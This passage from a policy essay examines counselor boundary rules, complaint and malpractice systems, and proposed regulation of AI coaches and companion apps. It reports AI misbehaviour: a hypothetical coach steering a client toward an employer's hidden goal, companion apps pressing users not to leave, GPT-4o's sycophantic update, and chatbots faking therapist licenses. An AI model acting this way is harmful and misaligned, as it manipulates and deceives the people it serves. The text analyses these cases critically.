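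The stopping rule would limit steering somewhat, mainly by ending it sooner. The sleep client's coach gave her good advice about sleep, so her score might have improved within five weeks. A counselor would then have had to end treatment, but the coach had another month to ask about her old team. The rule would have removed that extra month, provided the questionnaire measured her sleep and the employer had no say in choosing it.

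## Boundary rules and conflicts of interest

Boundary rules are meant to keep counselors out of situations where they want something from a client. A helper in that situation can use the client's trust to get what she wants, sometimes without admitting it to herself. For example, if a counselor rents a flat to a client and he talks about moving to another city, she has a reason to hope he stays, and he trusts her enough to listen to her.

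### Bans and matters of judgment

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) defines a multiple relationship as having another role with a client, having a relationship with somebody close to the client, or promising either for the future. Psychologists must avoid a multiple relationship if it could reasonably be expected to impair their work or if it risks exploiting or harming the client. Other multiple relationships are acceptable, such as when a village psychologist buys bread from a client's bakery.

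Sex with a current client is banned outright. Most other ties are left partly to the professional's judgment.

| Situation | Counselors (ACA, 2014) | Psychologists (APA, 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with a current client, or the client's partner or close relatives | Banned | Banned |
| Taking on a former sexual partner as a client | Banned | Banned |
| Sex with a former client | Banned for five years; after that, the counselor must assess in writing whether it could exploit or harm the client | Banned for two years; after that, allowed only in "the most unusual circumstances" |
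| Counseling friends or relatives | Banned if the counselor can't stay objective | General test for multiple relationships |
| Personal contact with a current client on social media | Banned | General test for multiple relationships |
| Barter | Allowed if the client asks, nobody is exploited or harmed, and local professionals accept the practice | Allowed if it neither exploits the client nor interferes with treatment |
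| Gifts from clients | Depends on the gift's value and on both people's motives | No specific rule |

The waiting periods are somewhat arbitrary. Counselors also had a two-year wait until 2005, according to Counseling Today's *New guidelines on dual relationships* (2006). One of the code's revisers told Counseling Today that some may see the exact number as arbitrary, but that the revisers wanted counselors to have more time to reflect. The psychologists' wait is shorter, but a psychologist who starts a relationship after it must prove there was no exploitation, given factors such as how intense the therapy was and why it ended. The American Counseling Association's 2026 draft keeps the five years but drops the written assessment.

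Counselors may sometimes go beyond the usual limits of the job, for example by attending a client's wedding or visiting a client's sick relative in the hospital. The 2014 code of the American Counseling Association requires them to write down the reason, the likely benefit and the expected consequences, beforehand if possible. Writing this down beforehand makes counselors think about their motives while they can still decline.

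Neither code seems to have a specific rule on self-disclosure, meaning what a counselor tells clients about herself. In a 1987 survey by Kenneth Pope and colleagues, more than 90% of the psychologists had used it as a technique. The usual advice is to ask whose need a disclosure serves. A counselor might mention her own divorce to make a client feel less ashamed of his, or because she is lonely and wants someone to listen.

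### How often therapists have sex with clients

The best-known figures come from anonymous surveys of American therapists. The table gives the share who reported sexual contact with clients.

| Survey | Profession | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holroyd and Brodsky, 1977 | Psychologists | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Pope and colleagues, 1986 | Psychologists | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| Gartrell and colleagues, 1986 | Psychiatrists | 7.1% | 3.1% |
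| Pope and colleagues, 1987 | Psychologists | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Borys and Pope, 1989 | Psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Bernsen and colleagues, 1994 | Social workers | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Pope later pooled eight such surveys and got 6.8% for men and 1.6% for women. These are probably underestimates, because 30% to 74% of therapists didn't reply to the surveys in the table, and offenders had the most reason not to. Newer data are scarce. In Vesentini and colleagues' (2022) survey of 786 Flemish therapists, about 3% had started a sexual relationship with a current or former client.

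In 1991 Pope and Valerie Vetter asked psychologists about patients who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. Half had treated at least one. The psychologists thought about 90% of these patients had been harmed, and 80% of those whose sexual involvement began only after therapy had ended. People who return to therapy are more likely to have been hurt, so the shares among all such patients may be lower. The 80% figure is still a reason to have some waiting period, though it doesn't help much in choosing between two years and five. Only about 12% of the patients had filed a formal complaint.

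Much less is known about other boundary violations. *Ethical and Legal Issues for Mental Health Professionals* repeats a claim from 1991 that multiple relationships, including sexual ones, account for most disciplinary actions by state licensing boards. That claim is old, and disciplinary actions don't show how often therapists commit these violations.

Offenders don't seem to be mainly people who never learned the rules. *Confronting Risky Temptations in Professional Practice*, written by ethics committee veterans, recounts serious cases involving members of state licensing boards and more than one past president of a state psychological association.

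### Whether laws and discipline reduced it

Wisconsin made sex between therapists and clients a crime in 1984, and more than 20 states have since done the same. Boards also revoke therapists' licenses for it. In Pope's pooled analysis, therapists' self-reports of sex with clients fell by about 10% each year, which suggests the rules worked.

The surveys can't show that, however. Therapists may have become less willing to admit, even anonymously, to something that was now a felony. Most of the questions also covered a therapist's whole career, and a lifetime figure can fall only slowly, as older therapists retire. The drop among male psychologists from 9.4% to 3.6% in surveys published a year apart must therefore largely reflect who replied, how they read the question, and how honest they were, more than any change in behavior.

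Some of the decline may still be real, but too much else changed at the same time to attribute it to criminal laws. Patients won large lawsuits, insurers limited their coverage for sexual misconduct, and training programs began to discuss the subject openly. Nobody seems to have compared misconduct in states before and after they passed criminal laws, the way Griffin Edwards compared homicides before and after duty-to-warn laws. It is reasonable to believe that the threat of prison and a lost career deters some people, but there is no good evidence of how many.

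### What boundary rules do about steering

Boundary rules remove some of the reasons a counselor might have for steering a client. For example, a counselor who is barred from renting a home to her client has no financial reason, as a landlord would, to discourage him from moving away.

A counselor can also steer a client when she has nothing to gain. She may sincerely believe that work is good for people, or that couples with children should stay together. She can press that view for months without breaking a boundary rule, and her sincerity may make her more persuasive. The rule against imposing values covers her, but an investigator can't look up her beliefs the way they could look up a lease.

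The codes also tolerate one private interest in almost every paying client: a counselor in private practice loses a fee when he leaves.

The employer's hidden aim in the sleep client's case is closer to a conflict of interest than to a multiple relationship, because the coach had no second relationship with her. The psychologists' rule on conflicts of interest requires them to refuse a role if a financial or other interest could impair their objectivity or expose the client to exploitation.

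Standard 3.11, which is less well-known, would have helped her most. It requires psychologists who work through an organization to tell clients beforehand what the objectives of the service are, who the client is, and who will see the information. If her coach had been a psychologist, he would have had to mention the full-time hours before the first session.

### The provider's interests

The company that runs an AI coach has its own interests and can build the coach to serve them, although the coach has no romantic or financial interests of its own.

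| What the provider earns money from | What it has a reason to want from the client |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | To keep paying after she has reached her goal |
| Advertising | To spend more time in the app and buy things |
| Data | To reveal more than her problem requires |
| An employer's contract | To be absent less and work longer hours |
| An insurer's contract | To make a cheaper claim or go back to work sooner |

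A provider's interest can shape what an AI coach does without anyone feeling tempted. An engineer who tests two versions of a coach and keeps the one people use longer may never think of this as steering.

Advertising is fairly new to the main chatbots. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It said ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI set them itself and can change them.

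Existing tests mostly don't cover this kind of conflict. The Chinese benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes 129 scenarios on professional boundaries and multiple relationships, but the pressure in those scenarios comes from the client.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School study, examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. It provides the clearest evidence of a provider's interest affecting what its AI says to users.

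Across three datasets, users said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A provider that responds to goodbyes therefore reaches its most involved users.

The researchers then audited six of the most popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." Two coders judged the companion's final reply in each conversation.

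| App | Replies coded as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the first five apps, or 31% with Flourish included. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to be hurt, or pressed the user with questions. In 13%, it acted as if the user couldn't leave without its permission, for example by describing itself grabbing the user's arm.

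Some of these replies are milder than the word "manipulative" suggests. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a clingy reply may have been part of a character's role. The audit documents the apps' replies but doesn't establish whether anyone at the companies planned them.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, and it sold no premium add-ons at the time. Better incentives may have made it behave better than the other apps, but it is only one app, and it also differs from the others in its purpose.

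De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and people could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
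| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity kept people in the conversation after the last of these lines, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had just pretended to grab them.

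The effect is real but small in absolute terms, at less than a minute and a half of extra chat. The participants were also paid and had only just started chatting with Jessie, so the experiment can't show how the same lines would affect a lonely person after a year with one companion. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, especially when the chatbot's messages were needy or coercive. Competition may therefore eliminate the arm-grabbing before it eliminates "one more thing", which worked better and annoyed people less.

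When a chatbot tells a user "I need you," the statement is a form of self-disclosure, but the need is made up. A counselor who told a departing client that she existed only for him would risk serious discipline from her licensing board.

### The GPT-4o update

A provider can end up serving its own interest even if its chatbot never says anything clingy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much too agreeable. The updated model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

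OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

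OpenAI does not seem to have intended its model to flatter users. The company trained it partly on what people liked in the moment, and people like hearing that they are right. A counselor whose pay depended on a rating after every answer would probably start flattering clients too. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, but only after public ridicule, and no outside body could have forced it to.

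### Evidence on dependence

Later research suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

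*Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe dependence on the model appeared in roughly one conversation in 2,500. At that rate, a service with a million daily conversations would have 400 cases a day. Users were also more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. A provider that trained on those ratings would get more such conversations.

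The best causal evidence comes from a randomized trial that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in December 2025. They assigned about 3,500 people to models that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but grew more attached to them and more interested in having AI companions in the future. A month of heavy use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. A provider that looked only at return visits would still consider the product a success.

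### Utah's law

Utah has the most developed boundary rules for AI coaches. Its legislature passed *H.B. 452* (2025) unanimously, and the bill's sponsor was worried about sensitive data, advertising and deception, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chapter of the state code, contains the main rules. It covers generative chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations if the provider claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Scripted programs are exempt. The "reasonable person" test makes it harder for providers to avoid the rules by calling their product coaching.

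A chatbot provider may not sell users' health information or anything they type, or share either with third parties. There are exceptions for health information that a health care provider requests with the user's consent, that the user asks to have sent to a health plan, or that a contractor needs to keep the chatbot working, but there is none for sharing with an employer.

The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsor or business tie. The provider may not use what a user types to choose which products to advertise to her or to tailor how an advertisement looks. It also may not use her words to decide whether to show her an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. For example, if she writes that she can't sleep and has nobody to talk to, the provider may not use that to advertise a mattress,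 but it may apparently use it to decide to show her an advertisement for its own premium plan.

The chatbot must make clear to the user that it is an AI before her first session, when she returns after more than a week, and whenever she asks.

Utah's consumer protection division enforces these rules and can fine a provider that breaks them. An investigator can check compliance by looking at the provider's data contracts and advertising system, without judging whether any conversation was good counseling.

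A separate section, the Utah Legislature's *Mental health chatbots*, gives a legal defense to providers that file a safety policy with the state and follow it. They can use this defense if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the licensing law, such as practicing therapy without a license. It doesn't cover violations of the rules on data, advertising and disclosure.

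The policy must state the chatbot's purpose and limitations and describe 15 kinds of procedure. For example, licensed therapists must take part in developing the chatbot, and testing must show that it poses no greater risk than a human therapist. The provider must also explain how it "prioritizes user mental health and safety over engagement metrics or profit". This requirement comes close to a boundary rule for companies.

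That requirement is weaker than it sounds. Filing is voluntary, the section doesn't require the state to approve the policy, and the provider may use its own staff for the required reviews. The provider must keep records of the models and data it used, but the section doesn't mention records of what it rewarded the model for during training, which would be the best place to look for an engagement goal.

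The law also addresses only part of the sleep client's problem. If her coach counts as a mental health chatbot, the law would stop its provider from passing her messages to her employer. But the employer's instructions to the coach harmed her, and the law has no rule against those.

### Rules Utah could add

Before the first session, the AI coach could tell the client who is paying, what the payer hopes to get, and who chose the goal. Psychologists who work through organizations already have to do roughly the same. If an employer later changed the goal, the provider would have to ask for the client's consent again, as counselors must when they change roles.

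Requiring disclosure of conflicts of interest is inexpensive and probably safe from a free-speech challenge, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of jars of coins, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated the value more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

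Counselors may not take commissions for referrals. Similarly, an AI coaching provider could charge an employer a flat fee per user, with no bonus for each person who returns to full-time hours. This would remove a financial motive to steer users toward full-time work, which disclosing the bonus would not do.

One rule would forbid a provider to reward its model in training for longer sessions, more messages or more frequent visits. The rule would also have to cover how the provider chooses between finished versions, because always keeping the most-used version gets the same result. In August 2025 OpenAI said it didn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent but did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, which a rule that mentioned only minutes wouldn't cover.

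An early version of California's companion chatbot law would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but lawmakers removed the restriction before the final vote.

The main objection to a rule against training an AI coach to increase use is that continued use sometimes helps people. An eight-week sleep program can't help somebody who quits after two days, so its provider needs to know how many people drop out. The rule could let providers measure use but require them to train the coach on something else, such as clients' progress toward their own goals.

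An auditor could enforce the ban by reading the provider's training rewards and its reasons for choosing each new version. The auditor would also need to examine thumbs-up ratings, which caused the problem with GPT-4o. Each new version could also be given the Harvard test, which takes 200 short conversations. If no user is pressed to stay after saying goodbye in any of the 200, the true rate of such replies is probably below 1.5%.

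## Complaints, discipline and lawsuits

A client who believes her counselor has wronged her can complain to the licensing board or sue for damages. Both remedies come after the harm, and usually the client has to start them. A counselor can lose her license or her savings as a result, which gives her a reason to take the other safeguards seriously.

### One complaint in Oregon

Frank Canepa, a licensed counselor in Oregon, saw one client about once or twice a week from November 2020 to July 2023. This account comes mainly from his lawyers' court filing, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Petitioner's Opening Brief and Excerpt of Record* (2026), so it gives his side. The client talked about relationships with men and women in at least 44 sessions, and Canepa never told her what he thought of them. In July 2023 she asked him for a personal blessing on her relationship with a woman. He replied that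 her choices mattered and his beliefs didn't. She pressed him for about twenty minutes, until he said that his Catholic faith prevented him from personally affirming same-sex relationships. She was saddened, came back once, and then ended the counseling.

Anyone, including a relative or a colleague, can complain about a counselor to Oregon's counseling board, as in most US states. Board staff first check whether the counselor holds a license and whether the alleged conduct would break a rule. An investigator then asks for records and the counselor's reply, and most complaints end at that stage.

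The board sent Canepa a notice accusing him of imposing his values, in breach of the counselors' code, which Oregon enforces as state law. He could request a hearing or risk an order by default. He requested the hearing, which an administrative law judge held in January 2025. The judge found against him, and the board adopted her recommendations that August. Boards don't have to follow the judge's recommendations. In an older Oregon case (Willamette University, 2014), the judge recommended no sanction for a counselor who had treated a ten-year-old, but the board suspended her license.

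Boards generally publish their final orders and report them to a national data bank that hospitals and other boards can check. The order in Canepa's case required six hours of continuing education, and the board then billed him $89,636.43.

The bill was for the cost of investigating and hearing the case, though his lawyers call it a fine. Oregon can fine a counselor at most $2,500 for a single violation. The lawyers also argue, with good reason, that the bill punishes counselors for asking for a hearing, because a case without one costs very little. A counselor who is fairly sure she did nothing wrong might still accept discipline if contesting it could cost her $90,000. Many states don't charge these costs, and New Hampshire caps them at $10,000.

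The board dropped the case in June 2026, after the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Chiles* that Colorado could not ban one side of a debate from counseling. Abuzeid's *Oregon withdraws disciplinary actions against Catholic counselor* reports that the board's notice, signed on June 5, cited *Chiles* as a reason, but Alliance Defending Freedom's *Oregon Tried to Punish Catholic Counselor for Not Affirming Same-Sex Relationships* (2026) says the withdrawal order gave no reasons. They may be describing different documents, since Abuzeid mentions both a filing with the appeals court and a separate withdrawal of the original charges. The board had already suspended the bill during the appeal, so Canepa probably never paid it. No appeals court decided whether the rule on imposing values is constitutional.

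The board read that rule too broadly when it held that communicating a value judgment was enough to "impose" it, even on a client who had repeatedly asked for it. The state's expert reasonably suggested that Canepa could have said he doesn't discuss his personal beliefs. One reluctant answer is hardly steering, though a client who wants her counselor's blessing after two and a half years evidently cares a great deal what he thinks.

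But it was easy to complain about, because the client heard the opinion, knew it was Canepa's and was bothered by it. Canepa never denied saying it.

### What happens to most complaints

California's Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses counselors, family therapists and clinical social workers, among others. *Enforcement Update* (Beaver, Hall and Castleberry, 2026) gives the board's figures for the year to June 2026. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) regulates 15 professions in the UK, including psychologists and arts therapists but not counselors. Its *Fitness To Practise Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) gives similar figures.

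| | California board, 2025/26 | HCPC, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 3,050 | 2,409 |
| Closed early | 1,039 without investigation | 949 before reaching a committee |
| Serious outcomes | 19 referrals to the attorney general, 18 citations | 146 sanctions |
| Serious outcomes as a share of complaints received | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Time | 73 days on average to close a complaint | Aims for about 17 months if a case goes to a hearing |

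The shares are rough because some of the outcomes belong to complaints from earlier years. They also don't show that the HCPC is stricter, since it covers paramedics and radiographers as well as psychologists and gets many of its cases from employers. California's 73 days is an average over complaints that mostly ended without formal action. A contested case can take much longer, as Canepa's did.

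The California board acted far more often on problems documented in records than on complaints. It referred 95 criminal conviction cases to the attorney general, five times as many as it referred from consumer complaints. It also issued 119 citations to licensees who failed an audit of their continuing education, compared with 18 over complaints.

The HCPC completed final hearings in 215 cases. Panels struck 59 people off the register, suspended 47, cautioned 20 and put conditions on the work of 7. Another 13 left the register by agreement, which the HCPC counts as a sanction. Almost all the rest ended without action. Psychologists had the highest rate of concerns among the 15 professions it regulates, at 11.5 per 1,000 registrants, though a concern is only an allegation.

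Complaints to the California board rose by 30% in a year, and the HCPC has since reported a 41% rise in concerns. Delays in Britain predate that rise. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the PSA* (2026), the HCPC has missed the standard for handling cases on time for eleven years in a row, and 40% of the cases in a recent audit had significant delays that were avoidable or unexplained. The Professional Standards Authority's *PSA publishes Annual Report and Accounts for 2025/26* describes delay as a major issue at seven of the ten regulators the authority oversees.

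Neither the California board nor the HCPC reports how many complaints concern imposed values or undue influence. Most HCPC hearings are about misconduct, and the regulator's list of typical allegations includes poor care, false records, and breaches of confidentiality and professional boundaries. Pressing a client toward a decision isn't on the list. It could count as poor care or a boundary breach, but its absence suggests that panels rarely see it.

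### Why steering seldom reaches a board

A client must notice the steering, object to it and be able to show it. Each of these is harder than it sounds.

Many people don't complain even about things they are certain to notice, such as sex with a therapist. British research suggests some reasons. Healthwatch Kingston's *Patients need clearer, more accessible complaints systems* (2025) reports that people often turn to a regulator only as a last resort, and mainly to protect future patients. In the Professional Standards Authority's *Let's talk about handling complaints in health and social care*, staff say that the process can seem "hostile" and that people worry about repercussions. This research was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common each reason is.

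The sleep client wouldn't worry about repercussions, because she believes going back to full-time hours was her own idea. She may also be happy with the change, since she has more money and sees her old team every day. If asked to rate the coach, she would probably give it five stars.

Suppose she becomes suspicious anyway and complains. An investigator asks for the transcripts and finds two months of friendly questions. He asks whether she wanted to go back, and she says that at the time she did. Unless he also asks for the employer's contract, he will close the case. Boards close far more serious allegations for lack of evidence. The California board's *Statistical Report on 805 Reports*, which summarizes what employers reported in 2025, includes one such case, an allegation of sexual misconduct with a client.

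### Malpractice

A lawsuit, unlike a complaint, can get the client money. She must prove that the counselor did not meet the standard of care, meaning the care and skill of competent counselors in similar circumstances, and that this injured her. She usually needs an expert witness to explain the standard.

Therapists disagree about a lot, so courts judge a therapist by what competent members of the same school of thought do, if that school is legitimate. They compare a Freudian with other Freudians, for example. In a May 2026 post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the law professor Bernard Bell observes that this could protect conversion therapists if a court accepts their approach as a legitimate school. But he thinks a therapist of any school should be able to recognize that a client's stated wish comes from his parents' pressure, or that treatment is making him worse and ought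 to stop.

The same argument would help the sleep client if her coach were a licensed counselor. The counselor might say that motivational interviewing always involves choosing which remarks to follow up on. An expert from any school of counseling could answer that the client never agreed to the goal those choices served.

Causation would be harder to prove. The client has to show what would have happened without the bad counseling, and she might have gone back to full-time work on her own. Bell describes the same difficulty for people who became suicidal after conversion therapy, and notes that bills in Colorado and California would make causation easier to prove in those cases.

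A client can also claim that the counselor didn't obtain informed consent. Some states require disclosure of what a reasonable patient would want to know before agreeing to treatment, while others require disclosure of what competent professionals normally disclose. A reasonable client would want to know that her employer was paying for a particular result. But under the draft legal standard Bell discusses, she must prove that she would have chosen differently had she known, that this choice would have been reasonable, and that the treatment then injured her. She can show very little injury if she sleeps well and likes her larger paycheck.

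Clients can also sue for consumer fraud, which doesn't require a professional standard of care. Bell cites a New Jersey case against JONAH, a group that sold conversion therapy. In 2015 a jury found that JONAH and its counselors, who included an unlicensed life coach, had broken the state's consumer fraud law by misrepresenting their services. Consumer fraud claims suit coaching better than malpractice claims do, because coaches have no license and no agreed standard of care.

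### What *Chiles* leaves standing

Bell argues that *Chiles* leaves malpractice claims intact and doesn't seem to stop boards from disciplining therapists in individual cases where their speech harms a patient. American free-speech law has generally allowed claims over harm to one person more readily than general bans like Colorado's.

He is probably right about malpractice, which the majority in *Chiles* distinguished from Colorado's law. The Oregon case makes his view of discipline look less secure. The board there had examined a single conversation and found that it harmed the client, but gave up before the appeals court could rule. Its case was weak because it had punished an opinion. As Canepa's lawyers pointed out, he would presumably have had no trouble if he had given the blessing. A board that disciplined a counselor for hiding an employer's goal would be in a much stronger position,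 because the discipline wouldn't depend on whether the goal was full-time work or early retirement.

Boards don't award damages, so they can skip the hard questions about causation. But Bell warns that they may be slow to act because they lack money or sympathize with their colleagues, and that they may pursue therapists who are merely unconventional. In lawsuits, jury verdicts can depend on how likable the client is and what the local jury thinks about the subject.

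Malpractice insurers may end up regulating some therapy. Bell suggests that they could refuse to cover conversion therapy or charge more for it, which would have much the same effect as Colorado's ban. Shield laws in some states limit what insurers can do about gender-affirming care. A Maryland bill would add a surcharge to conversion therapists' premiums to compensate people they harm, but Bell doubts that the surcharge would be constitutional.

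An insurer that covers AI coaches could ask who sets the coach's goals and whether clients know, and charge more if the answers are bad. Some insurers currently prefer not to cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

### Who enforces the AI laws

The state laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots differ a great deal in who can act on a breach.

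| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Does it give users a right to sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation | No |
| Nevada, AI therapy | State health officials | $15,000 per violation | No |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation | No |
| Tennessee, claims to be a professional | Attorney general | $5,000 per violation | Yes, under consumer protection law |
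| New York, AI companions | Attorney general | $15,000 per day | No |
| California, companion chatbots | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Yes |

A user who can't sue under one of these laws may still be able to bring an ordinary claim for negligence or fraud.

The size of a penalty depends on what counts as one violation. In Illinois, the provider of an unlawful therapy bot would pay at most $10,000 if the state treats the bot as a single violation, but could pay $20 million if it counts each of 2,000 users separately. Wysa puts the savings from the Travelers return-to-work app at $21 million, so an insurer or employer might regard the smaller fine as a minor expense.

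California's right to sue is valuable because users don't have to wait for an official to act. But users can sue only if a breach of that law injured them, and the law mostly covers crises, minors and disclosure that the companion is a machine. None of the six laws penalizes a provider for working toward a goal the client doesn't know about.

Officials can also use older laws. In June 2025, a coalition of consumer groups asked all 50 state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Character.AI and Meta for the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*. Reporters had found chatbots on both services that claimed to be licensed therapists and made up license numbers. A human who did this could face prosecution, but with a chatbot, an official first has to decide whether the company,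 the user who created the character, or nobody was practicing.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The best-known case against Character.AI began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a companion character, died by suicide. The psychiatry editorial lists her claims, which included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices, but not malpractice. Malpractice normally requires a professional relationship, and a company that runs a companion app doesn't accept that it has one.

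In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's messages, but Conway said she was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle the case and several brought by other families, without disclosing the terms. The settlement came before a trial, so it left other courts with only one judge's early ruling.

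The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, and that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with their son. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three by people who said ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued as well. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was plotting against him. None of these cases had produced a verdict by early 2026.

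Product liability fits a hidden goal well in one respect, because the provider's instructions are part of the product's design. But it mostly compensates people for physical injury and property damage, and working ten extra hours a week is neither. A consumer fraud claim would suit the sleep client better, because she could argue that the provider offered her a sleep coach and concealed its other purpose. She would still have to discover that purpose and show a loss.

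Lawsuits are an effective way to obtain records, because a court can make an AI provider produce its transcripts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal confidentiality that protects conversations with a therapist. In a copyright case, a federal court has since ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, which is alarming for users' privacy. In a case about whether an AI coach steered a client, the client's lawyers should also request the instructions the coach was given.

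### A complaints body for AI coaches

The HCPC can't consider complaints about organizations and can't fine anyone. A complaints body for AI coaches would need both powers, because it would have no individual professional to discipline. For each complaint, it would also need the right to obtain the client's transcripts, the instructions the coach was running on at the time, and the contract with whoever paid for the coaching.

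Such a body could catch steering even if hardly anybody notices it. Suppose each steered client has a 1 in 500 chance of noticing and complaining. The chance of at least one complaint from *n* steered clients is then 1 − (1 − 1/500)^*n*. That is about 6% for a counselor who steers 30 clients and about 98% for an AI coach that steers 2,000 of an employer's staff. Because the coach had the same instructions with all 2,000 people, a single complaint could expose what happened to all of them.

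This works only if the investigator reads the instructions as well as the complainant's own chats. It also fails if the provider pays the complainant to drop the complaint, so the body should be able to continue the case without her.

An ombudsman could handle small losses that don't justify a lawsuit. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a useful model. It is free for customers, the industry pays for it, and its decisions bind the company if the customer accepts them. An ombudsman for AI coaching could order a refund or a modest payment. It would do less for somebody who never complains, so it can't replace an investigator who acts on patterns across many users.

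Mandatory incident reports don't depend on clients to complain or sue. Makers of medical devices in the United States have to report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. California also requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but its definition focuses on catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model. Neither system would cover a coaching problem such as two months of questions about a client's old team.

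A reporting rule for steering would need a trigger that people can check. One option is to require providers to report whenever they discover that a coach has been working toward a goal its clients hadn't been told about. The weakness is that providers would have to report themselves. Self-reporting isn't hopeless, since 318 of the HCPC's concerns came from professionals who referred themselves, compared with 192 known to have come from patients. But those professionals risk a worse outcome if they hide something, so for providers to do the same, the penalty for concealing an incident would have to be much larger than the penalty for the incident.

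Like boards, the body should publish its findings, including the provider's name, the coach's version, the faulty instruction and the number of clients affected. Employers could then check a provider's record before buying. The provider should also have to tell each affected client directly, because a client who thinks the idea was her own has no reason to search a public register.

Regulators can already order a company to change or withdraw an AI product. In 2022 the FTC settled a case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to pay $1.5 million and delete the data and any algorithms it had built from them. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. Both orders relied on privacy law, so a regulator would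 need new authority to act over the behavior an AI coach encourages.

Somebody should also be able to challenge a decision that is too lenient on the provider. The Professional Standards Authority can appeal such decisions by British health regulators' panels. It completed 24 of these appeals in 2025/26, and 21 succeeded or ended in a settlement.

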